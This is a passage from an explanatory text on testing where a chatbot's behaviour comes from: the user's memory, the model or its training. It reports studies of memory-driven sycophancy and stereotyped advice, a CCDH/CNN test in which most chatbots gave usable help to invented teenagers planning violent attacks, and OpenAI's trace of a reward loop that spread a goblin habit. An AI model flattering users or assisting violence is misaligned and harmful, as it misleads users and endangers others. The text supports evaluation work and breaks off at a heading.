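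Two copies of a chatbot can also form a loop by talking to each other. For the Claude 4 system card in 2025, Anthropic connected pairs of Claude Opus 4 with minimal instructions, such as telling them they had complete freedom, and analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns. Although no person had supplied the theme, between 90% and 100% of such exchanges soon turned to consciousness, and most then moved on to gratitude, cosmic unity and sometimes empty messages standing for silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained for it. The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which the model had a specific task or role, including harmful ones. But when Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the mysticism began, so the mystical ending partly reflects a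 setup that kept them talking.

Later models end self-conversations differently. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic describes 200 self-conversations for each of several models. The blissful ending occurred in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none by models from the 4.5 generation onward. Opus 4.6's conversations most often ended with an exchange of single emoji, and 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to stop. A baseline measured on one model may therefore be useless for a model released a year later.

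Other companies' models have characteristic endings too. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Different models' debates started out alike but separated over time, until each model's final answers occupied their own region of the embedding space. The distance from each model's final answers to the nearest other model's was greater than the typical spread among its own. The pattern also appeared when the researchers repeated selected debates. It appeared again when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing sides, so the debate format alone doesn't explain it.

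A loop shows the direction of a tendency much better than its strength in ordinary use. The Claude conversations are not evidence that a third of bedtime stories from Opus 4.1 would end in cosmic unity. But loops do show that the 100-story test can miss how a tendency changes over repeated steps. Perez and colleagues found that Mistral-7B looked less toxic than Llama3-8B after one step and considerably more toxic after nine. If the user in the invented example kept all the stories in one chat, fresh sessions are the wrong comparison for the fourth week. The tester needs a second baseline of many chats without user information, each containing four weeks' worth of stories prompted only by the same plain request. Conversations in which a real user reacts to each story need a different kind of analysis.

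### Requests with almost no content

Another way to look for a model's habits is to give it a prompt that specifies almost nothing. *SynthCLIP* (2024) reports that when a language model was asked for image captions without a topic, the captions were always about nature. Anthropic repeatedly sent Claude models the single word "hi". In informal trials, Claude Opus 4 offered a fun fact for each number in the count of messages, while Opus 4.6 produced musical parodies. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic studied on a larger scale, often wrote serial stories over dozens of turns, many of them touching on loneliness. The user's input was the same for each Claude model, so the differences came from the models or from chance.

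In June 2026, users asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to restore a photograph that did not exist, and posted the disturbing pictures they got. Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* describes a reporter's attempts to do the same. ChatGPT first replied, correctly, that there was no picture to restore, but when the reporter varied the request, it produced strange and sometimes disgusting scenes. Most of Gemini's pictures were odd but fairly harmless, though the third was so bad that the site did not publish it.

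Although nobody had asked for horror, these pictures may not show what the systems draw by default, because even an empty request has wording that can influence the result. "Restore" implies an old or damaged photograph, and faded faces and decay are familiar material in horror, so the word may have suggested the genre. The reporter also suspected the wording, because it pushed the system to produce a picture and discouraged it from asking questions. The posted pictures don't show whether memory was off, so some could reflect stored information about the people who made them.

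Selective posting adds to the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people try the request and 2% get a frightening picture. If half of those 200 people post theirs, but only 1% of the other 9,800 do, the public sees 100 frightening pictures and 98 harmless ones, so a 2% rate looks like about 50%.

Using several neutral wordings helps with the first difficulty. For the nightly stories, the tester could run "Write a short story", "Please write a story of about 500 words" and "I'd like something short to read" 100 times each, and report the rate of violence for each wording. The prompts should leave out "gripping", which would make danger more likely, and "bedtime", which would make it less likely, unless the user's own request contained them. Similar rates would suggest that the violence doesn't depend on one phrase. If it appeared under only one wording, the tester would investigate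 that wording first.

Schaeffer and colleagues show how much a prompt's wording can matter. They asked for originality in their metaphor prompt, or told the model to avoid the obvious answer. With the strongest versions of the prompt, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. It fell from 39% to between 18% and 20% of all answers, partly because the labelling model could classify fewer of them. A tester who excludes unclassified answers can therefore get a very different rate from one who counts every answer. These prompts were designed to increase variety, so neutral rewordings would probably have smaller effects.

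No set of wordings is completely neutral. Using several can rule out the influence of any one phrase, but not of an idea they all share. Anthropic varied the opening instruction in its later self-conversations, but every version was a phrasing of "You may act freely in this open-ended context", and telling a chatbot that it is free may prompt it to talk about what it is.

Counting every output removes the bias caused by selective posting, if the tester sets the number of runs beforehand. The June screenshots can't provide such a count, because nobody knows how many people got a dull landscape and posted nothing.

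## Changing the user's information while keeping the model

The baseline rate is measured without the user's information. To find out what a particular user's information adds, the tester restores it and then changes it, keeping the model, the request and the company's instructions the same. In the invented example, the tester changes the memory, which contains the line "enjoys true-crime podcasts".

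### Four changes to the memory

| Change | What the model receives instead | What a fall in violence would show |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | No profile or memory | The stored information, or the presence of any stored information, made violence more likely |
| Swap | Another person's memory, of similar length | Something particular to this user's memory made violence more likely |
| Inversion | The same memory with one preference reversed | The model responds to which way the preference points |
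| Deletion | The same memory without one entry | That entry made violence more likely, given everything else in the memory |

All four use the earlier subtraction, P(*V* | *m*, *c*, *θ*) − P(*V* | *m*′, *c*, *θ*), where *V* is a violent story and *m* is the user's memory. They differ only in what the tester uses as *m*′, the replacement for *m*.

Removing the memory changes the most at once, because it takes out the podcast line, every other fact about the user, a few hundred words of text, and often an instruction to use the memory. Swapping in a stranger's memory still gives the model text and the instruction, but the text describes a different person. It is better to spread the runs over several strangers, since any one of them might happen to love horror films.

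Deletion is the most precise change, but it can miss a real cause. Suppose the memory also contained "is reading a detective's memoirs". Either this line or the podcast line might be enough to produce murders in the output, so deleting only one would not change how often they appear, and the tester would wrongly conclude that neither line matters. The tester should therefore delete entries on related subjects together first, then one at a time. It also helps to add the podcast line to another user's memory. If violence rises there too, the line has its effect without the rest of the first user's history.

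Inversion would change the line to "dislikes true-crime podcasts". If the killings then stopped, the model would be responding to the preference. If they continued, the mention of crime alone would be enough to produce them, and it would make little sense to say that the model was catering to the user's taste.

In a commercial product, removal and deletion are fairly easy, but users can't usually load somebody else's memory. A tester can instead switch memory off and paste each version of the memory into a new chat. The original version has to be pasted in too, because a model may respond differently to pasted text than to text the product supplies in the background. The tester should also alternate between versions over the same days. If all the original runs came first and the company then updated the model, the update would look like an effect of the memory.

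### The same subtraction, one word at a time

Removal can also show where in a text the user's history has its effect. Zhao, You and colleagues (2025), in *NextQuill*, describe a method for training models to write in the manner of a particular user. It relies on comparing two predictions for each fragment of text:

*f*(*x*, *h*, *y*₍<ₜ₎, *θ*) − *f*(*x*, ∅, *y*₍<ₜ₎, *θ*)

Here *x* is the request, *h* is the user's history, ∅ is an empty history, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is everything written before fragment *t*. The function *f* gives the model's prediction for that fragment. The result is the prediction with the history minus the prediction without it.

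Suppose a model is writing a story and has reached the words "She opened the cellar door and found a". In this invented example, adding the user's history to the input raises the probability of "body" as the next word from 0.03 to 0.20, a difference of 0.17. For a word like "the", which any story needs, the difference would usually be close to zero.

In Zhao and colleagues' causal notation, *do*(*h*) means that somebody has set the history rather than observed it. This matters when comparing real accounts, because people who listen to true crime may also ask for darker stories. Finding more murders in the stories from their accounts would therefore not show that the memory produced them. Setting the history while keeping the request fixed removes this problem.

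The researchers apply a similar comparison to reviews that people wrote themselves. A film review may contain words that anyone might use, such as the lead actor's name, as well as pet phrases particular to the reviewer. If the user's history raises the estimated probability of a word by more than 0.05, the method treats the word as driven by the user's preferences and gives it much more weight in training. On book reviews, a small Qwen model trained this way scored 0.232 for word overlap with what the user had written, against 0.166 for the best competing method. In a check on 50 training examples from each dataset, the user's history also changed the trained model's predictions more than those of a model with ordinary fine-tuning. How much a user's history affects a model's predictions therefore depends partly on how the model was trained to use it.

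The word-by-word difference leaves out the memory's effects on earlier text because it keeps everything already written, as does deleting the podcast line late in a long conversation. To measure the full effect on a story, the tester has to generate whole stories under each version of the memory. The word-by-word method also needs the model's probabilities, which ordinary chatbot apps do not show.

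### What else disappears with the memory

Removal tests on real users' information are rare. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 students at American colleges used the study's chatbot for about two weeks, asking it whatever they would normally ask a chatbot and making an average of 90 requests each. The researchers then put ten questions about personal conflicts to five models. One question was whether it was wrong to leave a friend stranded at an airport and go to a hotel. The questions came from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as agreement sycophancy if it did not suggest that the person had done something wrong.

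Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's own conversations in the input, and with a memory profile of up to 20 sentences drawn from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
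| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The changes are regression estimates for a yes-or-no outcome, so they are roughly percentage points. Gemini's +45 is added to its 30%.

The memory profile came with a prompt telling Gemini to pick out the user's personality traits and use them in its answer, while the conversations had no such prompt. Removing the profile therefore removed the instruction too, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction may contribute more to Gemini's flattery than the information about the students does. They also found no significant link between a student's gender or politics and the size of the effect, but with 38 students, the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

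To control for the mere presence of text, the researchers gave the models unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, matched in length to each student's own. Agreement sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Most of Gemini's 12-point rise with the students' own conversations might therefore have occurred with anybody's. The Llama figures are less reliable because the model produced gibberish with 55% of the unrelated conversations and 38% of the students' own, and the researchers excluded those cases.

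The result was different in a second experiment, where Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own views. Adding a student's conversations made no significant difference overall. But students rated the match a quarter to half a point closer, on a four-point scale, when the model could infer their politics very accurately than when it could infer nothing about their politics. A model needs some idea of someone's politics to lean towards them, but it can tell people they did nothing wrong without that information. The same memory can therefore affect some content just by being present, even when its effect on other content depends on what it contains.

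*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, 2026) separates these possibilities more thoroughly. The paper also covers training, but its personalisation study keeps each of 14 models fixed and changes only the context. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw unwarranted agreement from a model talking to one of 953 invented people. They counted a response as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

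| Context added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The person's own profile, directly before the message | +6.97 |
| The person's own profile, then a long conversation that fits the person | +3.53 |
| The person's own profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long conversation involving an invented person, with no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
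| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
| A long technical conversation alone | −1.45 |

The last two rows test two other explanations, that any profile makes a model more agreeable and that any long input makes it less careful. Somebody else's profile has the same form as the person's own but had only a small effect, so the first explanation cannot account for most of the 6.97 points. The long technical conversation, with questions and answers in maths, science and coding, slightly lowered agreement, so length alone does not explain the increases with the other long conversations.

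The researchers had written each message for a particular person, so a mismatched profile was also less relevant to the message. The result may therefore show that a profile needs to be relevant to the message, no matter whose it is. A request like "Write a short story" isn't tied to any particular person, so a stranger's memory could influence the story as easily as the user's own. A swap that changed nothing would not show that memory was harmless.

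The technical text lowered agreement here, while Jain and colleagues found that unrelated conversations raised it in three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model in both studies, so the choice of models may explain some of the difference. The subject of the text may also matter, since a run of maths problems could make a model more likely to look for mistakes. No filler text is completely neutral, but for the nightly stories, an ordinary stranger's memory is a better control than a physics textbook.

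The table also shows that the position of the memory matters. The person's own profile added 6.97 points when it came directly before the message. When 32,000 tokens (fragments of text) of technical conversation separated the two, the profile added only 3.87 points beyond the effect of that conversation alone. A tester who pastes the memory just above the request may therefore get a stronger effect than the product would.

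### When a profile and a memory are both present

Many products use both a profile and passages from earlier chats, so a tester may want to know whether the two reinforce each other. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models with neither, with each alone, and with both. Its profiles list ten attributes, including age, profession, emotional state and a stated preference. Its earlier chats are invented conversations that fit the profile and touch on the question's subject but don't help answer it.

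The sycophancy score runs from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean less sycophancy. Averaged over the 13 models, the scores were:

| | No memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 86.9 | 67.3 |
| Profile | 30.9 | 25.3 |

The profile alone lowered the score by 56.0 points and the memory alone by 19.6. If the two effects added up, the score with both would have been 11.3. It was 25.3, so the memory lowered the score less when a profile was also present.

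For a smaller sample of 200 pairs of users and questions, each under all four conditions, the researchers fitted a regression to the original ratings, which run from 1 to 5:

*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × Profile + *β*₂ × Memory + *β*₃ × (Profile × Memory) + *u* + *ε*

*Y* is the rating. Profile and Memory are each 1 if present and 0 if absent, *u* accounts for some pairs scoring higher than others throughout, and *ε* is what remains unexplained. For sycophancy, the estimates were *β*₁ = −2.08, *β*₂ = −0.56 and *β*₃ = +0.33. *β*₃ is the interaction, the part of the effect that appears only when both sources are present. Together, the profile and memory lower the rating by 2.31, compared with 2.64 if their separate effects were simply added.

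Wang and colleagues conclude that the effect of combining the profile and the memory saturates. One reason may be that the two contain much the same information. Another may be the scale itself, since an answer already rated 1 cannot go any lower. Among the individual models, GPT-5.4-mini is an exception, dropping 34.9 points with the profile, 27.6 with the memory, and 79.2 with both, which is more than the sum. A tester therefore can't predict from the average how a particular product will behave, and testing the profile and the memory one at a time could understate their combined effect.

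The researchers also measured what they call irrelevant personalisation, in which a model brings personal details into an answer that doesn't need them. When asked what GDP measures, Claude Haiku 4.5 defined it correctly but then compared it to crime statistics, because the profile described a retired police officer. This behaviour is more like the invented example than agreement is, since the podcast line also appears where nobody asked for it. The profile lowered the rating for this behaviour by 2.05, and the memory had no significant effect of its own.

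The behaviour also depended heavily on instructions. When the researchers asked the models to consider first whether the personal information was necessary for the answer, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100, with the same profile and memory still in the input. A tester could try this with the nightly stories by keeping the podcast line and adding "use my interests only if I ask you to".

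### How the user can set the direction and the model the readiness

Two other results from Wang and colleagues seem to contradict each other. For the first, they took 1,000 questions that had drawn sycophantic answers and asked the model each one again under 20 personalisation conditions. They then sorted the questions by how many of the personas, or user descriptions, produced sycophancy.

| Category | Share of personas that produced sycophancy on the same question | Share of questions |
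|---|---|---|
| Generic | At least 75% | 57.8% |
| Mixed | 25% to 70% as printed, presumably meaning 75% | 36.7% |
| Profile-specific | 25% or less | 5.5% |

Only 5.5% of the cases depended on a particular kind of user, which looks like strong evidence that the model was the source. For the second test, the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, from A over B to B over A. The answer flipped in 94.8% of cases. This looks like strong evidence that the user was the source.

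The first test measures whether the answer leans towards the user, and the second measures which way it leans. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.4 evaluated the philosopher Hegel for a user who favoured pragmatism and found German idealism obscure. The model wrote that Hegel "often seems to turn insight into fog". For an admirer of Hegel, the same tendency would probably have produced praise. Both answers would count as sycophantic in the first test but would lean in opposite directions in the second.

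A toy formula makes this clearer. Let *d* be +1 for a user who likes Hegel and −1 for one who doesn't, and let *r* be the model's readiness to follow, from 0 to 1. The lean of the answer is then

*L* = *r* × *d*

Swapping one user for another doesn't change *r*, the size of the model's lean towards the user's opinion, so the behaviour looks generic. Inverting the user's preference reverses the sign of *d*, the direction of the lean, so the answer flips. If *r* were zero, the user's opinion would make no difference, and if the user had no opinion, the model would have nothing to follow. In this sense, the user determines the direction of the lean and the model determines its size. How much of the output to attribute to each is a separate problem.

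Calling output "generic" does not mean the model would produce it without personal information. All 20 conditions included personal information, so the test does not show what happens without it. The removal results do show this. The average score was 86.9 without a profile or memory and 30.9 with a profile. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding the profile lowered the score from 55.1 to 0.9. (The paper's text gives these figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its results table lists them under Pro.) A model can have a strong tendency that mostly doesn't show until the model is given a user's preferences.

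The 57.8% also seems to conflict with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that using somebody else's profile made little difference, because the two studies counted different things. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only failures to challenge a claim the user had made in the message. Wang and colleagues counted any shift towards the user's stated preference, and under their scoring guide an answer that explicitly mentions the preference gets the worst rating, even if its evaluation is otherwise fair. Much of what they call sycophancy is therefore mirroring in the sense defined earlier. The inversion result is convincing evidence of mirroring, since an answer about Hegel that follows the user in both directions can't come from the model alone.

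### Forty-one violent stories

The tester in the example now runs the nightly request 100 times with each version of the memory and grades the results by the same rule as the baseline. The example and its figures are invented, and the intervals are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Memory in the input | Violent stories out of 100 | Range of plausible rates |
|---|---|---|
| None (the earlier baseline) | 6 | 2.8% to 12.5% |
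| The user's own | 41 | 31.9% to 50.8% |
| A stranger's | 9 | 4.8% to 16.2% |
| The user's own, without the podcast line | 12 | 7.0% to 19.8% |

The user's memory raises the rate of violent stories from 6% to 41%, far more than chance would explain. The rate is much lower with a stranger's memory, so having a memory is not enough to produce the violence. If the stranger's memory had also produced 40 violent stories, the tester would have looked for the cause in the instructions that tell the model how to use a memory, or in the effect of extra text.

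Deleting the podcast line lowers the rate by 29 points, with a plausible range of about 17 to 40, so the line is a major cause of the violence in this memory. The 12 violent stories that remain are slightly more than the stranger's 9 and the baseline's 6, but with 100 stories each, chance could easily produce differences this small. The tester therefore can't say whether another entry also contributes a little. A change to the product between the tests could also have caused the fall, so the result would be more secure if the tester put the line back and the rate returned to about 41%.

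The line's effect also depends on the model. The 29 points measure its effect with this *θ* and these company instructions, and another model given the same line might write about gardens. Each run is a separate draw, so no story in one batch has a counterpart in the other. We therefore can't conclude that the podcast line caused the violence in 29 of the 41 stories and that the other 12 would have been violent anyway.

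Published research provides only indirect evidence for such an effect, because all three sycophancy studies measured how models treat a user's opinions and none measured violence. A story request contains no opinion to agree with, and safety training may restrain violence more than flattery. The studies also varied whole profiles and conversations or reversed a preference, so they provide little evidence of how often a single stored line would matter.

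Their users are not very typical either. The Meta study used invented people, and Wang and colleagues used profiles that were invented or assembled from Reddit posts, each with all ten attributes filled in. A real memory has gaps, errors and trivia, which could dilute the effect of any one entry. Jain and colleagues used real conversations, but only from students using one chatbot.

Most of the scores also come from language models acting as graders. Jain and colleagues' grader matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report about 92% on one sample and 93% on another. Random grading mistakes tend to make a difference look smaller than it is. The problem is more serious if the grader makes different mistakes when a profile is present. Wang and colleagues' sycophancy grader was given the user's profile. Their human annotators agreed with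 it about 85% of the time, but they were checking its score and reasons, which is easier than scoring the output independently. For the nightly stories, the tester can keep the profile from influencing the grader by giving it only the story.

### A cause in the data is not a wish of the user

The deletion test would give the same result whether the user loved or hated the murders, and even if the podcast line were false, because the model responds to the text it receives. A large effect shows that the user's data contributed to the violence, but not that the user wanted it in any of the senses distinguished earlier.

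Some research blurs this distinction. Zhao and colleagues use the term "causal preference effect" for the difference that a user's history makes, and say it reflects the preferences the model has captured. That assumption is reasonable for a review the user wrote, because the user chose the words. But if a model wrote a story, the same subtraction would count "body" as the user's preference even if the user had hoped for a kitten in the cellar.

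Swapping profiles can show that a model's output depends on user details that are clearly not wishes. When Wang and colleagues had a model suggest common kinds of side income to users with different profiles, it steered women towards handicrafts and manual work, and young people towards online surveys and small digital tasks. It was less likely to suggest better-paid options such as consulting to users in poor physical health. The stereotypes came from the model, which had been given the users' gender, age or state of health. This was a case study of one question, and the profiles differed in several ways at once, so it is weaker evidence about any single attribute than a test that changed only that attribute.

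A large change in output may be poor evidence of whether people like it. In the same study, adding a profile lowered the average sycophancy score from 86.9 to 30.9, but annotators' average rating of the answers' usefulness rose only from 3.9 to 4.1 out of 5. The annotators judged answers meant for other people, so their ratings can't show what those people would have wanted.

To find out what the user in the example wants, the tester has to ask them. A fair way is to give the user ten stories written with the podcast line and ten written without it, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which they would like to receive in the evening. The user should choose before learning about the line, since someone who knew that their podcasts had caused the murders in the stories might feel obliged to defend or disown the podcasts. If the user prefers the quieter stories, their data caused violence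 they didn't want.

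## Comparing models and tracing a tendency to training

Changing the memory shows how strongly one model responds to a line about podcasts. To find out how far the result depends on the model, the tester runs the experiment in reverse, keeping the user's information and the request the same and giving them to a different model. The comparison measures

P(*V* | *m*, *c*, *θ*) − P(*V* | *m*, *c*, *θ*′)

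where *θ*′ stands for the second model and the other symbols mean the same as before.

In the invented example, the tester gives the nightly request to a second model, 100 times with the user's memory and 100 times without it, and grades the stories by the same rule as before.

| Violent stories out of 100 (invented) | No memory | The user's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6 | 41 |
| Second model | 4 | 10 |

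Without the memory, the two models differ by only two stories, which could easily be chance. A tester who compared only these baselines would have concluded that the choice of model hardly mattered. With the memory, the original model's rate is 31 points higher than the second model's, with a plausible range of about 19 to 42. The second model's rise from 4 to 10 may be chance, because the plausible range for that rise is about −1 to 14 points.

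The original model therefore tends to write violent stories when it has this memory, but has no unusual tendency to write them for everybody. Reading the second model's stories, as well as counting the violent ones, would also help. If many of them are about podcasters solving harmless mysteries, such as a missing cat, the second model uses the memory too, but for a different kind of plot.

Even if both models had written about 40 violent stories, the user's information might not have been the only cause. Models from different companies share many habits, such as comparing time to a river, and two models that respond to a podcast line in the same way may have learned to do so from similar training text.

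The comparison is more reliable the more closely the two models' inputs match. Running the request in two companies' apps compares the products, because the system prompt, the way the product presents the memory, and perhaps the sampling randomness also change. Software developers can get closer to comparing the models by sending both the same instructions and memory through the companies' programming interfaces, though some hidden differences may remain.

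Comparing successive versions of one model can narrow the search further. Two versions from the same company usually have more in common than models from rival companies, so a difference between them has fewer possible causes. If the newer version's output contained much more violence with the same memory and instructions, the company could check what it had changed in between. An outsider would know only that something had changed, and might not be able to repeat the test after the company withdrew the old version.

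### Ten chatbots and one script

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the news channel CNN compared how ten chatbots responded to teenagers who seemed to be planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika.

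The researchers posed as two invented 13-year-old boys, Daniel in the United States and Liam in Europe. According to Antena 3's *Investigație CNN*, a Romanian account of the test, they asked four questions. The conversation opened with signs of a troubled state of mind, moved to past acts of violence, and ended with requests for specific information about targets and weapons. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* adds that the researchers modelled the scenarios on real types of attack and planted clues a chatbot could have noticed, such as racist remarks or terms from misogynist forums. The researchers ran 18 scenarios and, according to CTech's *AI safety under fire as chatbots provide violent guidance*, analysed 720 responses.

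On average, the chatbots gave usable help in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%. ChatGPT helped in 61%, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, and Claude in 31%, according to Voronoi, which publishes data graphics. HuffPost Greece's *Έρευνα* reports that Claude refused in 68% of cases and My AI in 54%, and that no other product refused more than half the time.

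The percentages are consistent with 72 responses per product. If there were 72, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of responses that helped is 95% to 100% for Perplexity, 50% to 72% for ChatGPT and 21% to 42% for Claude. The true ranges are probably somewhat wider, because replies within one conversation influence each other. Chance still can't explain the gap between Perplexity and Claude, but it could explain why Claude refused more often than My AI. Claude and My AI differ more clearly in whether they discouraged the user. Claude did so in 76% of responses, while CTech lists My AI among the products that offered no meaningful prevention. Claude refused in only 68% of responses, so if both figures cover the same responses, it sometimes discouraged the user and helped anyway.

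These answers clearly came partly from the invented boys' messages, which asked about weapons and targets. But some products helped three times as often as others, and because every product received the same script, that difference must come from the models or from what the companies built around them.

The test can't separate those two. Character.AI, which actively encouraged violence in seven cases, is a service where people talk to characters, so its answers came from a model playing a part. Snap has said it built My AI on models from OpenAI and later Google. If that was still true in late 2025, My AI's frequent refusals may be due in large part to Snap's own instructions and filters.

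OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading", Irish Examiner reported. Google told AFP that the researchers had tested an older model that no longer powered Gemini, according to Malay Mail's *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026). That is a good reason not to apply the figures to the current Gemini, but it doesn't make them wrong for the product people were using that winter. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* also judged the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour.

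Two groups have since published their own tests. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) describes how the Christchurch Call Foundation tested 11 chatbots for the risk that they radicalise users.

These rankings don't show which model would fill a bedtime story with murders. The CCDH test measured how readily models assist someone who asks for help with violence, but the user in the invented example asked only for a short story. A model could refuse all of Daniel's questions about weapons and still write a murder whenever a profile mentions crime.

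### From the model to its training

Showing that a tendency comes from the model doesn't show which part of its training caused it. Training involves huge collections of text and pictures, several rounds of rewards, and thousands of decisions by the developer. People often name a likely cause because it resembles the output, but that is weak evidence, just as it is when blaming a podcast for a violent story.

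An early case involved Lensa, an app that became popular in late 2022 for turning users' selfies into stylised pictures. Melissa Heikkilä, then a reporter at MIT Technology Review, received 100 pictures of herself. Sixteen showed her topless, and another 14 put her in skimpy clothes and sexualised poses. The app depicted her male colleagues as astronauts and inventors. Heikkilä has Asian heritage, and a colleague with Chinese heritage got pictures like hers, while a white female colleague got far fewer nudes.

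Lensa used Stable Diffusion, an image model trained on a vast collection of pictures from the web, including pornography and racist and sexist stereotypes. The model most likely took the faces from the selfies but had learned from its training pictures what to associate with women who looked similar. This is a good explanation, but it rests on the output's resemblance to the training pictures and on a few colleagues' results. Retraining the model without the suspect pictures and giving it the same selfies would have been a firmer test.

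### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) gives a much fuller trace. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words typically appeared in metaphors, in answers unrelated to folklore.

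This comparison of versions suggested that something had changed in GPT-5.1 or in how people used it, but the numbers did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not investigate further until mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4 a few months later. It then found that the mentions were concentrated in responses that used ChatGPT's then-available "Nerdy" personality setting. This setting produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

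The contrast is larger than the two percentages suggest. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that 100,000 responses contain 150 goblins. Nerdy accounts for 2,500 of the responses and 100 of the goblins, or one goblin in every 25 responses. The other 97,500 responses share 50 goblins, or one in every 1,950. The rate under Nerdy is therefore about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

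OpenAI took the clustering as evidence against a broad internet trend, since a fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly among users. That is reasonable. The clustering does not, however, show that people who chose Nerdy wanted goblins, or even that the setting caused them. At least three explanations fit a ratio of 78:

- People who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games and novels. Running the same requests with and without the setting would test this.
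- The instructions behind the setting may produce goblins in almost any model. They described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and called for playful language. The passages OpenAI published never mention goblins, but a model might take the hint. Giving the same instructions to an older model, or to another company's, would test this.
- Training may have taught this particular model to use creature metaphors when it receives those instructions. Testing this requires access to the training.

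OpenAI thought the instructions explained part of the quirk, but it also suspected the training because the quirk kept growing from one model to the next.

#### The reward

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a request, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. One of OpenAI's scores, or reward signals, was meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to help compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher.

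Comparing answers to the same task rules out one explanation for the clustering, because a fantasy fan's question can't raise the score of one answer over another answer to the same question. The figure counts the datasets in which creature answers scored higher, but doesn't measure how much higher. An answer with a goblin in it may also be more playful in other ways, and those may have raised its score. A stricter test would replace "little goblin" with "little problem" in an answer and score it again.

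#### How the habit spread

The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, so it could not directly explain goblins in ordinary conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without those instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. In the invented illustration, if the Nerdy rate doubled from one goblin in 25 responses to two, the rate elsewhere would also roughly double, from one in 1,950 responses to two. Most people outside Nerdy would still never see a goblin, but the habit would be growing there without any reward for it.

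OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have spread the habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a goblin.
3. The model becomes more likely to write such answers, so goblins appear more often in what it produces during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which the model learns to imitate the answers it is given.
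5. The model becomes still more likely to write about goblins, and the next batch of answers contains more of them.

In the fourth step, the habit can spread beyond the Nerdy setting. A rewarded answer that mentions a goblin can become a general example of good writing, and a model that learns from it may mention goblins to a user who never chose Nerdy.

A small preference can grow quickly in such a loop. Let *p* be the share of answers that contain a goblin, and suppose that an answer with a goblin is *w* times as likely as one without to become an example for the next round. If the model then reproduces exactly the mix in its examples, each round multiplies the odds by *w*:

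*p*(next) / (1 − *p*(next)) = *w* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

With an invented *w* of 1.5 and a starting share of 2%, the goblins' share rises to 3.0%, 4.4% and 6.4% in the first three rounds and passes half in the tenth. If *w* were 1, it would stay at 2%. Real training mixes in a great deal of other text, which would slow the rise, but the calculation shows how this could happen without anyone intending it or rewarding it strongly.

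OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tics, while most mentions of frogs were justified.

#### What happened after the fix

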